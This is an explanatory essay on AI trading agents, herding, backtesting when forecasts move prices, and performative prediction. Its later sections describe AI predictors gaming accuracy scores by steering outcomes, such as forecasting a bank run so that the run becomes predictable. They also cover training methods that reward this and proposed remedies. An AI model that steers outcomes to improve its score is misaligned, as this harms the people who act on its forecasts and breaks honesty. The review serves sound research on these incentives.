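Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models herd in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated laboratory experiments with language models in place of people. Each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. The models relied mostly on their own hints and herded less than people had. But when explicitly told to maximize profit, they could be led to follow the crowd in cases where that was the best choice.

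*TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compared different models in a simulation using Apple, Google and Nvidia shares from the first quarter of 2024. Given identical market conditions, the models often made different decisions. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Grok-4 earned about 30 percent on average but at some point lost about 12 percent from their peak. Two smaller models, Gemini-2.5-lite and Claude-Haiku-4.5, earned less than 4 percent and lost less than 2.5 percent. The results of the 19 students and faculty members who took the same test were in between.

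This is decent evidence that a market with several models would contain several kinds of trader. It is weaker evidence against crowding, because four large models from two companies had roughly the same risk tolerance. The test covered only three stocks and one quarter, so the results depend heavily on how much Nvidia each model happened to hold. A model's results also changed with the information it received and how the researchers organized its work, so two funds using the same model could still trade differently.

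Li and colleagues also found that the models tended to treat everything they retrieved as equally reliable. Their remedy is to ask several models and give more weight to claims the models agree on. This may well protect one fund from a false report. But if many funds did it, they would all favor the claims that most models accept, and any error those models shared would get through at every fund.

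A similar problem arises when models invent signals. Tang, Mai and colleagues argue in *AlphaAgent* (2025) that language models without constraints mostly propose variations on famous ideas such as momentum and company size, which adds to existing crowding. Their system compares the formula for each new signal with a library of known ones and penalizes overlap. In simulated trading from 2021 to 2024, its signals beat the S&P 500 by 8.7 percent a year after costs and didn't noticeably weaken. The signals haven't been tested in a market where other funds run the same system.

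### What worries regulators

In its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. The committee also said that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, named correlated trading as one of the main dangers of AI, along with dependence on a few suppliers. In October 2025, it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 noted that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively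 managed stock funds took more than a year. The IMF expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but possibly more volatile under stress.

These are mostly warnings about what could happen. The August 2007 losses at quant funds, which used much simpler methods, are still a clearer case of similar models failing together than anything regulators have attributed to language models.

### Could similar models make markets better?

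The optimistic case is that language models could help the many investors who currently ignore most news, especially about small companies. In the theoretical part of their paper, Lopez-Lira and Tang divide investors into attentive ones, who understand most of the news at once, and inattentive ones, who catch up later. The price is an average of everyone's estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones. Giving inattentive investors a good language model moves the price toward the correct value sooner. The delayed drift in the price disappears, and so does the profit from predicting it, but people who buy or sell the share for other reasons get a fairer price.

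This can be true even if the models all make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the average of 100 partly similar estimates, each with a typical error of $5, had a typical error of $3.03. If everyone switched to a single model with a typical error of $2, the price would usually be more accurate, but no trader would have a different estimate on a day when the model was off by $20.

AI might also widen the range of views by making analysis cheaper. A small fund that once relied on the same few brokers' reports as everyone else can now use AI to search thousands of documents for answers to its own questions. Meng and Chen assume that human investors' errors are independent, which makes AI look worse by comparison. But people also read the same newspapers, attend the same business schools and, as the history of published signals shows, trade on the same papers. The effect of AI on the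 range of views depends on whether AI traders are more alike than the people and simpler programs they replace, and nobody seems to have measured that with actual holdings.

Today's AI traders probably speed up the correction of ordinary pricing errors, at least for news that is easy to read and cheap to trade on. The danger is greatest when many funds that use the same model have also borrowed heavily, because a shared error then forces them to sell together. Regulators could try to limit this danger by requiring firms to use a variety of models. But Meng and Chen point out that regulation can also make firms trade more alike, if it requires them all to use the same risk model and pass the same stress test.

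## Can a predictor that moves its target be tested before it is used?

Before a fund trades with a new model, it usually runs a *backtest*, which applies the model to past prices and adds up the profit the fund would have made. At each point in the history, the backtest gives the model only the information that was available at that time. If the model buys 10,000 shares at $50.00 and the recorded price a day later is $50.50, the backtest counts a profit of $5,000.

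This calculation assumes that past prices would have been the same if the model had been trading. A real order for 10,000 shares might have pushed the price to $50.20 before the fund finished buying, and other traders might have acted differently the next day.

In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) inserted large orders into a replay of one hour of real trading. The price jumped after each purchase and then drifted back toward its recorded path, because the historical orders kept arriving unchanged. In a simulated market with 100 simple traders who could react, the price settled at a new level instead. The researchers couldn't tell which result was more realistic, because the same day in a real market can't be observed both with and without the order.

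### Flaws that better data can fix

Many backtests of language models also have more ordinary problems. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 studies for six threats to validity.

| Threat | Example of the problem | Studies it applies to | Studies that fully met the reporting standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The model reads a corrected news story before the correction came out | 14 | 0 |
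| Model memory | The model learned in training how the share price later moved | 16 | 0 |
| Choice of assets | Researchers test companies that they already know became prominent | 14 | 0 |
| Costs | The test deducts commission but ignores other trading costs | 14 | 0 |
| Choice of settings | Researchers try 12 versions and report the best one | 16 | 0 |
| Market conditions | The test covers only a rising market | 14 | 4 or 6 |

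(The review gives the last figure as four in its text and six in its table.)

Some of these problems are easy to miss. FinCon, a paper on a trading system, considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so its choice of stocks depended partly on news coverage from the test period. FinMem, a paper on another system, picked the risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test. Costs can also matter a lot. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of the TradingAgents system in which costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

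The review covers a hand-picked sample and grades what the studies reported, so a low grade doesn't prove that a study's returns were wrong. A careful researcher could fix all six problems, and the backtest would then be a fair test of how the model would have done if it hadn't affected the market. It still wouldn't show how the market would have reacted to the model. Deducting an estimated price impact from each trade only partly helps, because it accounts for the cost of moving the price but leaves later prices unchanged.

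### Historical risk and deployment risk

Schmitt defines a model's *historical risk* as its expected error when no one acts on its forecasts, and its *deployment risk* as its expected error when people do. The difference between them is the *feedback gap*. Deployment risk resembles the performative risk of machine-learning theory, but it also depends on how many traders follow the model, or how much money they trade on its forecasts.

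In Schmitt's simplest case, the outcome is

$$Y = \mu(H) + \beta A + \varepsilon$$

where *H* is the history the model observes, μ(*H*) is the outcome to expect if nobody acts on the forecast, *A* is the trade based on the forecast, β is the strength of the feedback and ε is noise. If nobody traded on the forecast during the recorded years, *A* was always zero, and

$$Y = \mu(H) + \beta \times 0 + \varepsilon = \mu(H) + \varepsilon$$

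Suppose the historical data point to a 1 percent rise and a fund buys one unit. If the feedback coefficient β is 0.5, the price rises by 1.5 percent. If β is −0.5, it rises by 0.5 percent, and if β is −2, it falls by 1 percent. All three markets would have produced the same historical data, so the fund can't find out which one it is in by collecting more of those data.

### When the better forecast becomes the worse one

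Feedback can also reverse the ranking of two models. Schmitt compares two forecasters who see the same signal *H*, which has an average of zero and a variance of 1. The first forecasts the full signal, *H*. The second is cautious and forecasts only 0.25*H*. If a forecaster predicts *cH* and a share α of the market adopts the forecast, the resulting trades push the outcome the other way:

$$Y = H - \gamma\alpha cH + \varepsilon$$

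The forecaster's average squared error, beyond the part due to noise, is then

$$\bigl(c(1 + \gamma\alpha) - 1\bigr)^2$$

With an impact coefficient γ of 1.35, the two forecasts compare as follows.

| Adoption | Excess error of the full forecast | Excess error of the cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 44.4% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.82 | 0.17 |

A backtest measures only the first row, where the full forecast is perfect apart from noise. At full adoption, users of the full forecast react to a +1 percent signal by trading so heavily that the price falls 0.35 percent. Users of the cautious forecast trade a quarter as much per unit of signal, and the price rises 0.66 percent.

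Someone who knew γ could do better than either. At full adoption, a forecast of 0.43*H* has no excess error because, like the wheat forecast that came true, it already allows for its own effect.

The less cautious the second forecast is, the less feedback it takes to reverse the ranking. The forecast of 0.25*H* is more accurate than the full forecast only when γα is above 0.6, but a forecast of 0.9*H* is more accurate once γα passes about 0.05. If publication alone lowers a typical signal's return by about 20 percent, γα is about 0.2, which is high enough for 0.9*H* to be more accurate than the full forecast, but not for 0.25*H*.

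Schmitt invented the coefficient of 1.35 for illustration. The model ranks forecasts by prediction error, and ranking them by profit can give a different order. If a trader's profit is the position size times the outcome, the full forecast earns nearly twice as much as the cautious one at 44 percent adoption, where their errors are equal. It stays more profitable until adoption reaches about 59 percent. The model also covers only one step, so it leaves out how today's trades change the prices that the forecaster will use tomorrow.

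### How far does an order move the price?

Researchers have measured one part of the feedback, price impact, quite precisely. If an investor trades *Q* shares of a stock on a day when the whole market trades *V*, the price moves on average by about

$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where σ is the stock's daily volatility and *Y* is now a constant near 1. This is the *square-root law* of price impact. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested it with records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. Across 2,299 estimates for individual stocks, the average exponent was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a small bias in their method. The constant averaged 0.84, so with a volatility of 2 percent, an order for 1 percent of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.17 percent.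 *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same exponent for Apple's shares, with a constant of about 0.7.

Researchers still dispute why the law holds. In *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) examine a recent proposal that it follows from the unpredictability of price changes, and object that this would require participants in an anonymous market to work out which trades come from the same investor. They favor a mechanical explanation based on the volumes that buyers and sellers have to match. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) also argues for a mechanical origin, using Tokyo data. Until the cause is settled, it is risky to apply the law to conditions where nobody has measured it, such as most of the market trading on one model.

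A backtest may be good enough for a small trader. Schmitt proves that the feedback gap is at most the product of three quantities: the average size of the trades, the most that each unit traded can shift the outcome, and the most that the error can change per unit of that shift. If each $1 million traded moves the price by at most 0.01 percent and a fund trades $2 million at a time, its average absolute error can change by at most 0.02 percentage points.

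The square-root law sets no such maximum for very small orders, so a fund can use the law instead. An order for 0.01 percent of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.017 percent, which hardly affects a forecast's accuracy when the stock moves 2 percent a day. It could still matter for profit if the expected gain on the trade is only 0.05 percent.

### Experiments that reveal feedback

To measure feedback directly, someone has to vary the trades for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Ordinary trading records aren't enough, because a model buys when it predicts that the price will rise, and the price might have risen anyway. *Price Impact* (2009) points out that trades can correlate with price changes even if they have no effect on prices.

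A fund could flip a coin each time its model wants to buy, and place the order only on heads. The average difference in price between heads and tails would then be the effect of the order. Schmitt proves that randomized trades reveal β in the linear model, with an error bound proportional to 1/√*n* after *n* trades. But if an order moves the price by 0.1 percent and the stock's volatility is 2 percent a day, the fund needs about 7,200 heads and 7,200 tails to put the effect three standard errors above zero. *Getting More for Less* (Webster and Westray, 2025) proposes a statistical method for drawing firmer conclusions from small live trials like this.

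Some funds already randomize how they trade. In 2016, the trading group AHL Partners randomly assigned about 2,300 orders in ten futures markets to either a human trader or an algorithm, each of which split large orders into smaller ones. According to *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017), one method lost an average of 0.55 hundredths of a percent to unfavorable prices and the other lost 1.60, though the firm didn't disclose which was which. The method used for one order had little detectable effect on the next, which makes the comparison easier to trust. But AHL would have placed every order anyway, so the experiment measured the difference between two ways of trading rather than the effect of trading versus not trading.

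Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events with a currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They bet in randomly chosen markets until the estimated probability had risen or fallen by 5 percentage points, and made no trades in the rest, which served as a control group. The gap between the raised and lowered markets was 10 points at first, about 7.5 after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders only partly corrected the changes, even though the bets contained no information.

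Markets with more traders, or with a probability estimate available elsewhere, were harder to move. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their results with a 1998 experiment in which Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and canceled them before the race. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Feedback measured in one market may therefore poorly predict feedback in another.

Outside markets, engineers can learn something about how forecasts affect outcomes by recording the forecasts that people receive. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that these records are necessary but often not sufficient to identify those effects. Suppose a bank's model predicts default from income alone, and the bank charges more interest when the predicted risk is higher. Everyone with the same income gets the same prediction,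 so the bank can't tell whether low earners default because of their income or because of the interest rate.

Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this. Limiting the model to a few possible grades can also help. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff between two grades have almost the same income but pay different interest rates, so a jump in defaults at the cutoff is probably due to the rate. A third solution works when the predictions follow a more complicated curve than the direct effect of income does. If defaults have the same extra bends as the predictions, the predictions probably caused those bends.

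Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census data with simulated reactions. When none of the three conditions held, forecasts for a new model were less accurate if they took the recorded predictions into account. The method assumes that a forecast affects only the person it is about, so it doesn't suit traders who all face the same price.

Simulators avoid the expense of live trials, but they have to react realistically to trades. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models that generate artificial streams of orders, each on five Nasdaq stocks, by inserting a series of 100 small purchases or sales and measuring how far the price moved. The impact grew as a power of order size, with an exponent between 0.63 and 1.21, compared with about 0.5 in real markets. Quadrupling an order would therefore multiply its impact by between 2.4 and 5.4 in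 the models, but only about double it in real markets.

Real impact also fades after the trading stops, falling to about half its peak after ten times the length of the trading period. The simulated impact didn't fade, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the models' short memories. A plain replay of historical orders passed their checks for realistic price behavior perfectly but had no impact, so passing those checks doesn't show that a simulator responds realistically to trades. Engineers would need to calibrate the simulator's responses against real trades before using it to estimate deployment risk.

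### Why a small trial can miss mass adoption

A successful trial by one fund may be weak evidence of what will happen when its competitors adopt the same model. In *Co-impact*, Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) studied 7.7 million large institutional orders in American stocks. They found that prices respond mainly to the net total of everyone's orders, however many investors placed them.

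Suppose a fund buys 0.1 percent of a stock's daily volume. With the same volatility and constant as before, the square-root law gives an impact of 0.05 percent. If 100 funds use the same model and each buys that amount, together they buy 10 percent of the volume and move the price by 0.53 percent. Each fund faces ten times the impact it measured on its own.

Randomizing one fund's orders wouldn't reveal this even after the others had adopted the model. The other 99 funds buy whether the coin lands heads or tails, so their impact appears in both groups and cancels out. The fund would find that its own order adds only about 0.003 percent. That is correct for one more order, but the fund would be badly wrong to conclude that the model hardly affects the market.

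The same problem can hide a change in the ranking of models. In Schmitt's example, a trial at 5 percent adoption gives the full forecast an excess error of 0.005 and the cautious one 0.54, so the full forecast looks far better. If the trial also measured the feedback, researchers could extrapolate to full adoption, but they would need to know how the feedback grows with adoption. Raising adoption from 5 to 100 percent multiplies the impact by 20 if it is linear and by about 4.5 if it follows the square-root law. Neither figure accounts for borrowed money, which can force funds to sell together after a loss, as it probably did in August 2007.

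A better trial would randomize stocks instead of funds. Many funds could agree to use a model on a random half of the stocks but not the other half, then raise the amount they invest in steps. This would measure their combined impact at each level, although some of that impact would spill over if the funds sold stocks in the second half to buy stocks in the first. The trial would cover only the levels of adoption it reached, and good results would give other funds a reason to copy the model, which would push adoption higher.

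## Does rewarding accuracy teach a predictor to steer?

Engineers who can measure a predictor's error in use can also train the predictor to reduce that error. Training may improve the forecasts, but it may also reward the predictor for making outcomes easier to forecast. The result depends on how the engineers score forecasts and choose among versions of the predictor.

### Why accuracy usually rewards honesty

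A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 percent. If her employer scores her by absolute error, her expected error is 0.42 if she forecasts 70 percent and 0.30 if she forecasts 100 percent, so exaggerating improves her expected score. If the employer squares each error instead, the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

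If *f* is the forecast and *p* the true probability, the expected squared error is

$$(p - f)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The first term measures the forecaster's inaccuracy, and the second measures the randomness of the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to explain how rewarding accuracy can stop encouraging honesty. Forecasting rain doesn't change the chance of rain, so the second term stays at 0.21 and the forecaster can lower the total only by being honest. When a forecast does change *p*, the forecaster can also lower the total by pushing *p* toward 0 or 1.

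Suppose depositors read a forecast of their bank's chance of failing, and their reactions would make a forecast of 5, 50 or 95 percent correct. The expected squared errors are 0.0475, 0.25 and 0.0475. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy will avoid forecasting 50 percent, but has no reason to prefer 5 percent to 95 percent, even though the bank would probably survive in the first case and fail in the second.

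With a slightly different bank, ruin gets the better score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. A forecast of *f* produces a true probability of

$$f - 1.5\,(f - 0.1)(f - 0.6)(f - 0.9)$$

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are correct. Squared error ranks the possible forecasts differently.

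| Forecast of a run | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of certain disaster scores best. It is wrong about 5 percent of the time, but it makes the run more predictable than any correct forecast would.

### How inaccurate can the best-scoring forecast be?

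Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is incorrect in some situations, even when only one forecast would be correct. If people's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth responses, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct unless it rules out some outcome entirely.

Their bound for squared error with two outcomes depends on α, the most that the true probability can change, in percentage points, when the forecast rises by one point. The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most α times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. The biased coin's 7.5-point exaggeration equals this limit.

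The table below assumes that the response is a straight line and that 60 percent is always the correct forecast, with an expected error of 0.240.

| Influence of the forecast (α) | Best-scoring forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 0.160 |

A forecaster with little influence gains almost nothing by exaggerating, and training might never produce this behavior. The best forecast reaches 100 percent by the time α is about 0.44, and above that the reward for exaggerating grows quickly.

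Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, which is about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For two outcomes, a rule can make the gap as small as its designer likes, but the rewards for precision become extremely uneven. An expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near 67 percent and a few cents for the same precision near 50 percent. For three or more outcomes, no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. Even a rule that produced only correct forecasts would still reward some of them more than others, so it might not save the bank. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents simple rules that discourage manipulation, in a model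 that also includes audits.

### Do predictors learn to exploit the reward?

A score can favor steering even if the predictor never learns to steer. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019, according to LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*) is about a company whose staff argue over this possibility after building a machine that forecasts anything.

In the story, people act on the machine's forecasts, so several different forecasts might each come true. Some of the resulting futures are easier to predict than others. The story argues that if any part of the machine's training favors low error over the long run, that part will also favor forecasts that bring about the predictable futures, even though nobody gave the machine a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about any AI that maximizes its long-term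 accuracy.

A reply to *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, an essay on the same forum, objects that ordinary training should prevent this. If a predictor sacrificed accuracy now to make later forecasts easier, gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its current error, would weaken whatever part of the model caused the extra errors.

Experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, largely support the objection for plain gradient descent but not for some other methods. In one test, a tiny model repeatedly forecast two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the honest forecast was always zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one number made the other stop varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, the total expected squared error per round is 2 with honest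 forecasts and about 1.25 with steering. Steering raises the error immediately and lowers it one round later.

Plain gradient descent almost never led to steering, but *population-based training* often did. This method trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to steer in the previous round has a lower error now, so the method copies it. Steering was more common when replacements were more frequent and when populations were larger, since a large population is more likely to include such a learner.

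A second test used programs designed to maximize only their immediate reward. Defecting earned a program half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next, so these programs should always have defected. But with Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each action and involves no population, three of five programs cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. A program usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was often also receiving the reward for having cooperated the round before, which raised its score for cooperating.

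Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts what readers will click. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove some types of reader away faster. This extra change appeared only among models with accuracy above 60 percent.

These experiments are from 2020 and used models far simpler than today's. They show that some training methods can produce steering, but not how often current systems do it. The selection step in population-based training seems the most likely to carry over, because a company does the same thing by hand when it runs several versions of a forecasting model and keeps whichever has the lowest error in use.

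### Can designers remove the reward?

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding a predictor only for forecasts that nobody reads. An automatic system hides a small random share of the forecasts and scores them once the outcomes are known. People can read the rest, but the predictor earns no reward for those. A hidden forecast can't influence its outcome, so a strictly proper scoring rule again rewards honesty.

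The drawback is that every forecast then describes a world in which nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, which did better when a forecast was public. A company that would earn 6 without a public forecast earned

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$$

after a public forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones didn't. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, and the training gave the network no reason to make it.

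Leaving out people's reactions to a forecast is less of a problem when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that lead them to prevent the harm. The paper also describes a version in which forecasts go unread only in the system's internal planning model, so users can read all the real ones. But investors usually want to know where a price will be after everyone has reacted, and this method doesn't reward predicting that.

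*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting training instead. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and engineers never reward it or choose between versions based on what happened after people used its forecasts. It can still forecast the effects of publishing a forecast, as it does for other events. When several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. For the bank, such a rule could select the 5 percent forecast, which accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer.

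A proof puts the chance of producing a dangerous predictor at no more than *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. The argument that both numbers should be small is theoretical and not based on measurements. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions among several predictors.

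The restriction would be costly for a business, which could no longer keep whichever version performs best with customers. It also leaves the feedback in place, because outcomes shaped by today's forecasts can still enter the data for a later predictor, even though nobody rewards the current one for shaping them.

Boeken and colleagues suggest a score that counts only the forecaster's inaccuracy, (*p* − *f*)², and gives no credit for predictability. If a fraction *q* of *n* similar events happen after the same forecast, an unbiased estimate of this term is

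$$(q - f)^2 - \frac{q(1 - q)}{n - 1}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 similar banks a 5 percent chance of failure and 8 of them fail. The squared gap between her forecast and the observed failure rate is 0.0009. Subtracting 0.0007, the estimated part due to chance, leaves an estimated inaccuracy of about 0.0002. Under this score, correct forecasts of 5, 50 and 95 percent are equally good, so she no longer has a reason to avoid the unpredictable 50 percent case, but she also has no reason to protect a bank. The method needs several comparable events, which may not exist for something as rare as a financial crisis.

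### Scoring predictors against each other

Another remedy starts with *conditional forecasts*, which predict the outcome of each action people might take. During an epidemic, a forecast of many infections may lead to restrictions that prevent them, making the forecast wrong. A forecaster can avoid this error by giving one number with restrictions and another without them. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the conditions cover every path by which the forecast affects the outcome.

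Conditional forecasts create a new way to cheat. Suppose a manager will choose whichever of two projects has the better forecast. Project A has a 50 percent chance of success and project B has a 25 percent chance. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20 percent chance, the manager picks B, and the false forecast is never tested. An honest forecast for B then has an expected squared error of only about 0.19.

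*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this incentive by giving each of two forecasters her own score minus her rival's. Pushing the manager toward B makes both forecasters' task easier by the same amount, so neither gains from it. If the manager believes the more favorable forecast for each project, one honest forecaster is also enough to keep A under consideration. Hudson proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, and concludes that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

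Hudson tested relative scoring in simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without it, models became more accurate about the action the decision-maker took but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With it, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. Relative scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

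Hudson's proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information, and the simulations are very simple. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, which leaves the forecaster free to influence what the professor orders. Listing the actions behind a bank run would be much harder, because thousands of depositors decide separately whether to withdraw.

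### What if the predictor earns a profit instead?

Traders earn the difference between a price and an outcome, which gives them another reason to steer. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if a bank fails. Someone who buys a million contracts for $50,000 and then causes the failure makes $950,000, because the market didn't expect it. A forecaster paid only for accuracy would gain nothing by raising the bank's chance of failure from 5 percent to 95 percent, because the outcome is equally predictable either way. Demski's story also raises the danger of steering for profit.

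*Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) shows how a trader with no information about a company can profit by damaging it. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, of which $20 comes from a planned factory. A speculator shorts 100,000 shares at an average of $97. The managers take the falling price as a sign that well-informed traders doubt the plan, so they cancel the factory, even though it was a good investment. The shares are now worth $80. If the speculator buys the shares back at an average of $83, she makes $1.4 million. If the managers had ignored the price and it had recovered to $100, she would have lost $300,000.

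The strategy works only if nobody can tell the uninformed short seller from a trader with real bad news. It also works only for sellers. An uninformed buyer could push the price up and lead managers to build a factory they don't need, but the wasted investment would lower the value of the shares she had just bought. According to Duke University's *Manipulative short-selling* (2025), earlier arguments for banning short sales hadn't explained this difference between buyers and sellers. The difference may not hold when a high price helps a company directly, such as when it sells new shares to overexcited investors.

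Honest short sellers, by contrast, earn less if managers learn from the falling price and cancel a bad project, just like the speculator whose trades lead a regulator to rescue a bank. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012) conclude in *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage* that investors may therefore hold back from trading on bad news, so that it reaches prices more slowly than good news.

Goldstein and Guembel's result gives regulators a reason to restrict short sales, but heavy restrictions would also discourage honest sellers. In the model of *Price Informativeness and Corporate Investment*, moderate short-selling costs remove the incentive to manipulate, and higher costs make prices less informative.

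Some people have tried to profit by causing the losses they bet on. In April 2017, a man bombed the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German soccer club, after buying options that would pay off if the club's shares fell. A court convicted him of attempted murder the following year. In August 2000, a trader who had shorted the technology company Emulex issued a fake press release saying that its chief executive had resigned. The shares lost more than half their value within minutes, and he closed his position at a profit. The shares recovered most of the loss the same day.

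Neither man relied on managers misreading a price. The manipulation Goldstein and Guembel describe would be much harder to prove, because a short seller who manipulated the price may leave the same trading record as one who was honestly mistaken.

### Does competition restrain steering?

Competition reduces steering when each forecaster has little influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market's forecasts end up close to correct if every trader is small. In the earlier example with an influence of 0.4, a single forecaster announced 80 percent when the true probability was 68 percent. If ten forecasters shared that influence equally and each cared only about her own error, they would announce 60.7 percent and the true probability would be 60.3 percent. The outcome can still be bad, because small traders can settle on a correct forecast that a bank will fail even if none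 of them prefers it.

Many traders using the same AI model may provide much less competition than the same number of independent traders. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that a market of 1,000 agents running the same language model was equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing different models substantially reduced the overlap in errors. The experiment used factual questions whose answers the agents couldn't change, so it measured shared errors and not steering. But if copies of a model also respond alike to a chance to influence an outcome, their combined effect could be more like one large forecaster's than a thousand small ones'.

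Competition among traders paid for profit can both limit manipulation and encourage it. A large shareholder can buy shares to defend a company against a manipulative short seller, and rival traders can profit by correcting a false price. But letting more people bet on a company's failure also increases the number who have a reason to cause it.

Competition can also spread steering when customers choose forecasters by their past accuracy. Hudson names economic competition as one way steering could arise without anyone intending it. The effect depends largely on whether rivals forecast the same events. If two services forecast the same bank's failure, a run that makes the outcome more predictable improves both records, so neither gains an advantage. But when each service forecasts the behavior of its own users, the one that makes its users more predictable will have the better record and win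 more customers.

Krueger and colleagues used this difference to discourage steering. They moved learners among copies of the same task, so that when one learner made the task easier, the next learner benefited. In the two simple tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training in most cases, but it didn't work well in the simulated news service.

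## Do the market findings hold for AI forecasts outside markets?

Most AI forecasts guide decisions unrelated to share prices, such as which road to take, who gets a loan or which video to watch next. Whether the market findings apply to these forecasts depends on whether anyone profits by correcting a wrong forecast, how many independent predictors compete, and how soon the outcome appears. It also depends on whether people can opt out and whether their reactions offset or reinforce the forecast. The table gives rough answers, and every row has exceptions.

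| Setting | Who profits by correcting an error? | Independent predictors | When does the outcome appear? | Can people opt out? | Usual reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading signals | Any trader | Many | Days to months | Yes | Offsets |
| Route guidance | Each driver, slightly | A few | Minutes | Yes | Offsets |
| Search and recommendation | Almost nobody | One per platform | Seconds for clicks, much later for satisfaction | Partly | Reinforces |
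| Credit scores | A rival lender with a better model | A few | Years, and only if someone lends | Hardly | Reinforces |
| Chatbot advice | Almost nobody | A few | Often never | Yes | Depends on the question |

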